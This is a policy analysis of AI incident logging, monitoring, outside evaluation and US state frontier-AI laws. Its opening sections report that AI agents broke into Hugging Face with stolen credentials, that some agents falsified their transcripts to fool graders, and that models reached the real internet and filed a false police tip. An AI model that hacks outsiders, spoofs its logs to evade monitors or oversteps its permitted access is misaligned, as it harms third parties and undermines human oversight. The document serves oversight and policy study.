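Hugging Face noticed the attack from its own records. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts security signals flagged the intrusion, and other AI agents then worked through more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. The company published its findings on 16 July without knowing who the attacker was. Hugging Face and OpenAI later compared evidence and linked the attack to OpenAI's agents more firmly than either company's records could have alone. Login credentials that OpenAI found in its agents' files matched ones Hugging Face knew were stolen, and the address of OpenAI's package store appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

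Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The records were detailed, but they gave only approximate start and end times for each run and no times for individual actions. The investigators had to reconstruct those times and check them against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Many transcripts also had gaps, often because an agent's environment had reset and wiped recent activity. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board.

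Some agents had also falsified their records. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed a way to show one command while running another. In one test, the transcript shows a command to print "REAL" but the output "SPOOFTEST". METR found such fakes in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All were small, obvious experiments, though it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI states that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless its monitors use a different record. Chained hashes would not have helped, because the output was already false when the system saved the entry. A separate record of commands that the agents could not access might have exposed the difference.

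### Keeping logs and reading them

Anthropic's troubles in 2026 arose mostly because it had not searched its records for cases in which Claude reached the real internet during tests. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have done so and found three incidents, Fortune (2026) reported. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a wider search. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic says that Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions in these incidents, so the records were probably accurate.

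On 9 October Anthropic reported further unintended actions. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes another case, in which a model submitted forms to an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before that step. Anthropic could later identify the model, the day and the task, so it evidently had the records all along.

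A deployer could do the same and still comply with Article 26(6), which only requires it to keep the logs. Other parts of the Act require deployers to monitor high-risk systems and providers to collect data on their performance, but they don't specify how often anyone must read the logs or how many entries to check. A company normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, so if it never reads its logs, the reporting period may never begin. A stronger rule would set a maximum time between a logged event and its review, at least for actions that affect outsiders.

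Anthropic has since added a real-time monitor, which its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes as a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This should catch cases like the Hugging Face attack much sooner. But Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to be browsing the web when it sent the false tip, so the classifier might not have flagged it.

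People can't read hundreds of millions of transcripts, so companies have to use AI for much of the work, and AI makes mistakes. METR's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. It missed a large amount of data while preparing one chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Its summaries also tended to reflect the point of view of the agent they described. One summary did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously when it submitted changes to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. This inquiry would get no more than a 1 on the protocol's scales because it used the company's own logs and one of the models under investigation, but it was still far more informative than no outside inquiry.

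AI reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, so adding one helps less than adding an independent reviewer would. If *n* reviewers' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than three. A simple rule-based check, or a person who repeats the most important steps, may help more than a tenth AI judge.

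Outsiders can test how well a company reads its logs. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes making such work continuous. Evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, including agent logs and incident reports, and would publish detailed findings at least every three months. They would check whether the monitors cover the important activity, whether they flag harmful behaviour, and whether anyone acts on the flags, which OpenAI failed to do in June.

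### Privacy, storage and trade secrets

A detailed log also contains other people's confidential information. The recruitment agent's log would contain job applications, and Hugging Face's attack log contained working credentials. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats logs as a separate source of leaks that needs its own protection, and lists employees with privileged access among the possible attackers. The usual remedies are to limit who can open the logs, record each access, split duties so that nobody can both run the system and alter its records, and manage the encryption keys carefully.

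Data protection law also requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody can change. A company can avoid most of the conflict by encrypting the personal details, storing them separately, and putting only a fingerprint of the encrypted file in the chain. When the retention period ends, the company destroys the key, which makes the details unreadable but leaves the chain intact as proof that an entry existed.

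When Hugging Face tried to analyse its log with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

Storing text is cheap. If an agent produces one megabyte of log for each task and completes 10,000 tasks a day, six months of logs come to about 1.8 terabytes. Storing them would cost less than $40 a month at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte a month. Video from a biometric system would cost much more to store, and companies can reduce storage costs by keeping full records only for risky actions or for the most recent weeks. Reading the logs is much more expensive. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of AI credits, which OpenAI provided free, to study about 1,300 transcripts,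 or around $300 each. At that rate, studying Anthropic's 481 million transcripts would have cost almost $150 billion. Most of those were presumably much shorter, but a company that scans that many records can examine each one only briefly.

Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an agent's written reasoning can reveal how its developer trained it. OpenAI let METR read unredacted transcripts but allowed it to publish only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar terms for regular assessments. Developers could supervise evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work, limit what they take off the premises and bar them from joining a competitor for a time. Developers could also redact sensitive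 details but not criticism, and evaluators would tell readers whether the redactions affected the conclusions.

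## California: a vetoed testing requirement and the disclosure law that followed

At the end of August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first detailed US bill to make safety tests a legal condition for using and releasing the largest AI models. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, covers many of the same developers but mainly requires them to publish what they do. By Newsom's count, California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so either measure would reach much of the industry.

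### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have revised the compute thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

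The cost condition would have exempted more models as hardware improved. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million, which is above the $100 million threshold. If chips become twice as fast for the same rent, the cost falls to about $69 million and the same model is exempt.

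The bill's purpose was to prevent "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from one of two other causes: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or a model that commits what would be a serious crime with little human supervision. Other harms of similar severity also counted. The developer had duties at three stages:

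- Before training, it had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to include a testing procedure and be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it.
- Before release, or before any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm. It also had to put safeguards in place, keep test records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care that people could trace the model's actions back to it.
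- Each year, it had to re-evaluate its procedures and safeguards, send the Attorney General a statement of compliance bearing a senior officer's signature, and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor.

The bill would also have banned a developer from using or releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. It set no pass mark and did not require an official to approve a launch. The developer would have judged the risk first, and the Attorney General could have sued if the developer got it wrong. In deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared the developer's protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

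Before letting its own engineers use Heron for everyday work, the developer would therefore have had to decide whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, given that it gave testers working break-in code in 6 of 50 attempts. The EU's duties, by contrast, may not apply until a model goes on sale.

The maximum penalty would have been 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation that harmed people or property or put public safety in imminent danger, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. A court could also have ordered the developer to stop.

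### The arguments and the veto

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill amid concerns that it might hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Supporters could cite a statement by current and former employees of frontier AI companies about the technology's serious risks, which opened the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

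Supporters also thought the burden was modest. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, describes the required safeguards as mostly consisting of having a policy, publishing it and following it. This fairly describes the protocol but omits the ban and the yearly audit, which would have limited what a company could do even under a policy it had written itself.

The bill's critics had two good points. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they argued that the state could not add measures other than compute to the threshold as the technology changed, so the bill might eventually cover routine development while missing smaller models that had become dangerous through more efficient training. The term "unreasonable risk" was also vague, and a developer might have learned which risks counted as unreasonable only in court, after an accident. This legal risk was greatest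 for developers that let anyone download their models, because they had to consider what other people might do after removing the safeguards. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons for rejecting the bill:

- Size is a poor guide to danger. Smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security".
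- The bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. It applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions.
- Regulation should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities are developing.

Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols and that the state might have to act alone. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called the veto a setback for oversight of massive corporations, according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*.

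### How well the reasons have held up

Newsom was right that compute is an imperfect measure, as GPT-5 showed a year later. But the most alarming evidence of 2026 came from the companies the vetoed bill targeted. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating for hacking to its most advanced model, and its agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The fact that a compute trigger misses some dangerous small models is a better reason to add a second trigger, such as a capability score, than to leave large models without testing duties. SB 53, the law Newsom signed, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue, so it is more likely than the vetoed bill to miss a dangerous model from a small company.

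Newsom's argument about settings is part of a wider debate over whether to regulate models or their uses. Supporters of regulating uses say it leaves developers free to experiment, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that such rules can be as burdensome as rules on models. The Hugging Face attack is a difficult case for Newsom's side because OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking benchmark inside the company, and no hospital or bank had deployed them. A rule based on how customers use the system would not have applied.

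Howell (2026) makes a more moderate version of the argument in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* She thinks managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models, and that developers cannot manage it alone. Her view is compatible with testing the models as well.

Newsom has since moved away from parts of his reasoning for the veto. According to R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction*, his 2026 order on what AI the state may buy holds a tool that summarises meeting notes to the same standards as one that attempts predictive policing, the kind of uniform treatment he had criticised. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, he ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes this as reviving parts of the bill he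 had vetoed.

Of Newsom's three reasons for the veto, his request for evidence had the most effect. After the veto he convened the working group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener's next bill aimed to put the report's recommendations into law.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), the California Governor's Office presented the law as a way to build public trust while encouraging innovation.

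The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it suits reasoning models better than a count of the first training run alone. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

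A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal deployment. It must also describe how the company reviews its assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

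Every covered developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers have to report only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

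Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so it does not apply to a smaller company that fails to publish its transparency report.

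### What survived and what lawmakers dropped

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | In place before training, with a testing procedure | Published framework, with no deadline before training |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | Dropped |
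| Tests before release | Assessment of critical harm | Summary of the assessments the company's own framework calls for |
| Test records | Detailed enough to repeat the tests | Dropped |
| Unreasonable risk | No use or release | Dropped |
| Internal deployment | Same assessment and ban as for release | Confidential risk summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Outside audit | Every year | Dropped |
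| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Normally within 15 days |
| Highest penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

Lawmakers removed some of these protections in the last weeks before SB 53 passed. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Lawmakers deleted a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and made risk assessments of internal deployment confidential. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

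The committee's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes a draft that required developers to report any loss of control of a model that caused death, injury or property damage. The final law dropped property damage and covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. This change mattered within a year, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. Under the July wording, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that it had nothing to report, since its agents had stolen credentials and entered another company's systems.

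SB 1047 would probably have covered the attack too, if the models met its compute and cost thresholds. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls. An incident did not have to harm anyone, but it had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that this one did. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

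### Keeping the test records

SB 1047's rule on test records has received less attention than its ban, but it would have done more to let outsiders check a company's claims. The bill would have required developers to record the specific tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests, and to keep those records for as long as the model was available plus five years.

To repeat Heron's hacking test, an outsider would need the 200 tasks, the scoring rule, the exact version of the model, its safeguard settings, the tools it could use and the number of attempts allowed. With these details, the outsider might discover that the answers to nine tasks had been on the test machine, which nobody could learn from the 62 percent score alone. The outsider would also need access to the model, which the records clause did not provide. The yearly auditor was the most likely reader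 of the records, because the bill entitled auditors to the unredacted material they needed. But auditors had to check whether the company had met its duties, a narrower job than checking whether the model was safe.

SB 53 has a similar but much narrower five-year rule. If a developer redacts part of a document it publishes under the law, it must keep the redacted text for five years. The rule does not require the developer to keep the results of tests that were never included in the document. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice promise to keep their safety records for at least ten years.

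SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to keep records of certain customers, a requirement that SB 53 does not include. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer and log the IP address, date and time of each access. An investigator could have compared these logs with the developer's own account of its training.

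### The first year

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, examines how California should implement SB 53. One author has since joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the law. The study describes the law as a way out of a dilemma in which acting too early can entrench bad rules and waiting can leave people unprotected. It argues that lawmakers should first make companies produce evidence.

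Developers have published a good deal, though much of it resembles what they published before. The law accepts a system card as a transparency report, and the leading companies already issued system cards.

These documents are hard to compare because SB 53 prescribes no tests and no format for results. One company can publish a benchmark score while another offers a paragraph of judgement. According to the Carnegie study, California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and which companies the policy should cover.

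Readers also have few ways to check what developers tell them. The law requires a large developer to disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The July draft would also have required it to publish the results of outside assessments, how much access the assessors had before release, and what limits the developer had placed on them. Under that wording, a company that redacted most of an assessor's best evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's, would have had to disclose the restriction if the assessment was part of its safety checks for a release.

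SB 53 gives government bodies few tools to verify companies' claims, even though the Carnegie study presents it as giving them that power. No official has a right under the statute to test a model or demand the raw results behind a summary, although the Attorney General could seek such records in a lawsuit. The study itself concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents.

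Enforcement has the same weakness. The Attorney General can act if a company breaks its own framework, misses a report or makes a materially misleading statement, but the state did not consider penalties over Hugging Face because it found no duty to report. A $1 million fine would also be only 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly information on incidents, without naming the companies, and the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions.

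### Is disclosure enough?

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for regulating a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Anthropic changed its automated-research threshold repeatedly in 2026, which gives this argument some support. Bailey adds that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments.

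The reply is that an honest disclosure can still be wrong. If a test fails to draw out a model's full ability, as some of Anthropic's early tests did, an accurate summary of the results would understate the danger. SB 53 bans misleading statements but exempts those that a company makes reasonably and in good faith. Only someone who examines or repeats the test is likely to find the mistake.

Bailey's argument works best against rules that name a particular test or score, and SB 1047 named neither. It required developers to take reasonable care, a standard that could change with industry practice. The more serious objection to its ban was that developers would have had to guess what a court would consider unreasonable. Neither objection applies to the duty to keep repeatable test records, which works for any test a company chooses, does not delay a release by much, and costs little compared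 with training. If California had kept that duty and dropped the ban, SB 53 would have left evidence for a later auditor to check.

California lawmakers may revisit outside checks. Illinois has adopted the independent audits that California dropped, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that California legislators opened their new session in December with bills on independent oversight of frontier developers and on AI that improves itself. However, it also reports that a draft bill in Congress would override state laws on model development for three years.

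## New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Australia: laws and bills on outside evaluation

California lawmakers dropped yearly outside audits of frontier developers from SB 53 shortly before passing it. New York has since removed the audit requirement from its law, Illinois has adopted yearly audits, and the Massachusetts Senate has voted for audits plus an independent evaluation of the models. Australia is considering a law that would make developers allow such evaluations. None of the New York, Illinois or Massachusetts texts would stop a company from releasing a model that an outsider had judged dangerous.

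| | New York | Illinois | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Law, in force from 1 January 2027 | Law, adopted in 2026 | Senate text, in talks with the House |
| Main duties fall on | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Developers of frontier models | The same group as in New York |
| What outsiders must examine | Nothing | Whether the company follows its own framework | The same, plus the risks of its models |
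| How often | Never | Every year | Audit every year, evaluation at least every 120 days |
| What the public sees | The framework and a report on each new model | The framework and a report on each new model | The same, plus risk reports and both outsiders' reports, with redactions |
| Highest penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Auditing the company and testing the model

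A compliance auditor checks whether a company did what its safety framework promised. The company can easily pass that audit and fail an evaluation of how dangerous its model is, or the reverse, because the evaluation doesn't depend on what the framework promised.

Suppose the framework of Heron's developer requires stronger safeguards if a model solves at least 60 percent of the hacking benchmark with one attempt at each task. Heron solves 57.5 percent, so the company releases it with ordinary safeguards and publishes the score. An auditor reads the framework, the test records and the minutes of the release meeting, and finds that the company kept every promise. An outside evaluator then gives Heron better software tools and five attempts at each task, and Heron solves 75 percent. The company passed its audit even though Heron is much better at hacking than the company's test suggested,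 because the fault lies in the framework and the auditor had no mandate to criticise it.

Conversely, an auditor would have had to record a breach when Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, even if the delay made no model more dangerous.

Audits can still find dangers that tests of a model would miss. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI let its hacking tests continue after a security alert. No benchmark score would have revealed that weakness in its procedures. An auditor who traced a few old alerts from start to finish might have found it, provided the framework included a promise about handling alerts.

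### New York: the bill and the signed law

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in June 2025. That version, which closely resembled the bill Newsom had vetoed in California, barred a large developer from releasing a frontier model if the release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required the developer to record its tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

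Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and the duty to keep repeatable test records, and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours instead of 15 days, and created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

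The RAISE Act also lost its requirement for third-party evaluation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules for frontier AI, reports that an initial version included the requirement, that it met fierce opposition, and that the signed text makes such evaluation optional, so developers only have to disclose whether they used outsiders. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes months of negotiations with heavy industry influence before the audit clause was removed.

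California and New York have both considered banning releases that pose an unreasonable risk, but neither has enacted a ban. CSIS concludes that the most burdensome state proposals have failed, while those that mirror what companies already do have become law. That was a fair summary in June 2026, when its analysis ends, although Illinois had already gone further than most companies' existing practice.

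### Illinois: a yearly audit against the company's own rules

Illinois's SB 315 was the first US law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. It also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents and protects whistleblowers, according to *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

Accounts of the Illinois law differ on what outside evaluators examine. CSIS lists Illinois among the states that would compel third-party evaluation of models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes a narrower requirement, an audit of whether companies comply with their own standards. The narrower account is more convincing, partly because OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill but opposes the Massachusetts one, which would add an evaluation of the models. That position would be odd if Illinois already required such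 an evaluation.

The audit can indirectly cover how a model is tested, because it checks whether the developer followed its own framework. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's summary of the bill, lists the subjects that a framework must cover, including the developer's capability thresholds, its review of safeguards before release and third-party assessments of catastrophic risk. If a company promises in its framework that outsiders will red-team every new model for three weeks, an auditor can check that they did, but a promise only to consider outside testing where appropriate leaves the auditor almost nothing to check. The audit therefore makes it riskier for companies to break their promises, and gives them another reason to make vague ones.

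Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. Three technology trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it as premature because there were no certified auditors, audit methods or agreed safety standards. This objection has less force against a compliance audit than against a test of the model. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own written rules needs access and some technical knowledge, but not a settled science of measuring dangerous abilities.

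### Massachusetts: what Section 164 would require

The Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill worth about $575 million on 24 July 2026 that included AI rules, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The rules on frontier AI are in Section 164 of the Massachusetts Legislature's text.

Much of Section 164 follows SB 53, including its compute and revenue triggers. An amendment of 23 July, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), added three duties for large developers:

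- At least every 180 days, the developer must publish a risk report on its released models and on any internal model that is materially more capable. The report must contain enough evidence and reasoning for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the risk.
- Every year, an outside auditor must check the developer's compliance with its other duties on frameworks, transparency and honest statements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls.
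- At least every 120 days, an independent evaluator must assess each type of catastrophic risk from the developer's models, as well as their ability to automate AI research. The evaluator must also review the latest risk report and record any disagreement with it.

The developer must give the evaluator access to unredacted documents and its most capable models, and must respond reasonably to the evaluator's questions. The evaluator could therefore also examine a model that the company uses only internally. The evaluator publishes the report within 30 days of delivering it, and the company must link to it. Redactions are allowed only for reasons such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety.

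Those grounds would probably still have let Anthropic redact much of METR's best evidence. But Section 164 requires an evaluator to judge whether the redactions in a company's risk report were appropriate and how much they mattered, so readers would at least get an independent opinion of them.

The evaluator must be independent of the developer in its finances, operations and management. The developer can pay the evaluator a market rate if no other funding exists, but the payment can't depend on the result. Before accepting the work, the evaluator must send the developer and the state's attorney general a written statement of its funding and its recent work for the developer.

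The developer must engage an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report. If the evaluation itself must take place in those 30 days, a developer that reports only every 180 days will need another evaluation between reports, because 150 days pass between the end of one window and the start of the next. It would then need about four evaluations a year, while a developer that reports every 120 days could meet the requirement with three.

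### How close this comes to a condition of release

None of these evaluations has to take place before a release. A developer could launch a new model the day after an evaluation and sell it for almost four months before the next was due. The evaluator might already have examined that model inside the company, but the text doesn't require this. The developer's own transparency report is the only document required for the launch.

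The text is also vague about what an evaluator has to do. *Economic Development Bill*, a summary by state senator Will Brownsberger, describes in-depth safety testing every four months. But the clause on evaluations requires only an "independent assessment" that considers capabilities, threats and safeguards, and doesn't mention red teaming or benchmarks. It also doesn't entitle the evaluator to a version of the model without safeguards, as the EU's Code of Practice does when a test needs one. An evaluator could arguably satisfy the clause by reading the company's test results and asking good questions. The report must describe the method, so the public could see this, but explicitly requiring hands-on tests would be better protection.

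The penalty clause has a more serious gap, because it does not mention developers that never hire an evaluator. It covers developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make a misleading statement, fail to report an incident or break their own framework. The attorney general might argue that a developer with no evaluator had failed to publish the required link to the evaluator's report, but the developer could reply that there was no report to link to.

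The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, an earlier House proposal with a similar design, avoided this problem by expressly listing a missed evaluation as a violation and letting the attorney general seek a court order to compel the evaluation. It would also have covered developers that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, including those with little revenue, which the Senate's text would not cover until their sales grew. The House proposal was otherwise milder, requiring evaluations every 180 days and capping penalties at $1 million per violation.

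Section 164 also contains obvious drafting errors. One part of the bill starts the audits and evaluations on 1 January 2027, but under another the whole chapter takes effect on 1 July. A developer that changes its framework must publish the new version "not less than 30 days" afterwards, which literally requires it to wait a month. The drafters presumably meant within 30 days, as in California.

The Senate's text is stronger than SB 53 on incident reporting. It requires a report when a developer loses control of a model in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt, so it might have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

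### The dispute and the deadline

*OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) described the proposal as an attempt to set the country's strictest state-level AI safeguards. Among the companies that would have to comply, Anthropic supports the evaluations while OpenAI and Google oppose them, according to a report by The Information relayed in *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (Drecksler, 2026). OpenAI wrote to the negotiators in August that Massachusetts should copy Illinois, and later said it wanted independent assessments handled federally. Google objected that no testing standards exist yet, so companies can't be sure what results to expect or whether they comply.

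Google is right about the standards, but an unfavorable evaluation would have limited consequences. If an evaluator judged a model dangerous, the developer could not be fined for that. It would face a critical public report, which could drive away customers, and it could publish a reply. Uncertain methods would be a much stronger objection to a law that blocked a release after a bad result.

CCIA and SIIA (2026), two technology trade associations, told lawmakers in July that the audits could become "process for process's sake" without a trusted framework and qualified evaluators. They preferred the approach of Virginia and Connecticut, which are first studying whether independent verification is workable. The Senate's timetable gives this argument some support. The attorney general would have a year after the act takes effect to publish standards for evaluators, so if the bill became law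 in January 2027, the first evaluations could happen months before any standards existed. But a study can't show how well evaluators work with a company's unreleased models if no company has to give them access. A better compromise might be to start the evaluations on time and use the first year's reports to help write the standards.

The House passed its version of the bill by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July without any rules on frontier AI, so the two chambers have to agree on whether to include them. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that each chamber appointed three negotiators on 30 July. One of them, Senator Barry Finegold, sponsored the AI provisions. The talks were still under way on 3 December. The House's budget chief said that lawmakers might not finish all twelve bills then in negotiation, while his Senate counterpart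 was optimistic.

Both chambers must pass a common text by 5 January 2027, when the session ends, or the bill fails. The negotiators also have much else to settle besides the AI rules. The Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation (2026) counted 105 more policy proposals in the Senate's bill than in the House's. The negotiators could keep Section 164, drop it, or keep the yearly audit and remove the evaluations. The last option would give OpenAI roughly what it asked for and leave Massachusetts with a version of the Illinois law.

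### Australia's proposal

Australia's proposed AI standards legislation would require frontier AI companies operating in the country to allow independent evaluation of their models and to notify the government rapidly of incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests*. The legislation had not passed by 11 November, and Mills expected parliament to consider it further. Australian officials have argued that voluntary arrangements are not enough, citing a case in which an OpenAI agent accessed government files linked to an old Medicare data portal.

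A duty to allow evaluation differs from the duty in Massachusetts to commission one, because somebody else has to decide to test the model and pay for the work. That could make the evaluators more independent, since the developer wouldn't choose them, but no evaluation would happen if no qualified body came forward. Mills also reports that Australia has not specified which test methods would satisfy the requirement. The proposal is hard to compare with the American texts until Australia settles who may evaluate a model, when and how. It is also unclear whether a company would have to wait for the results before offering a model to Australians.

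### Who would do the work

Demand for evaluators is growing quickly. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and that lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do and what can go wrong. METR, Apollo Research and government bodies such as UK AISI appear most often in the public record of outside work on frontier models. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack relied on only three people.

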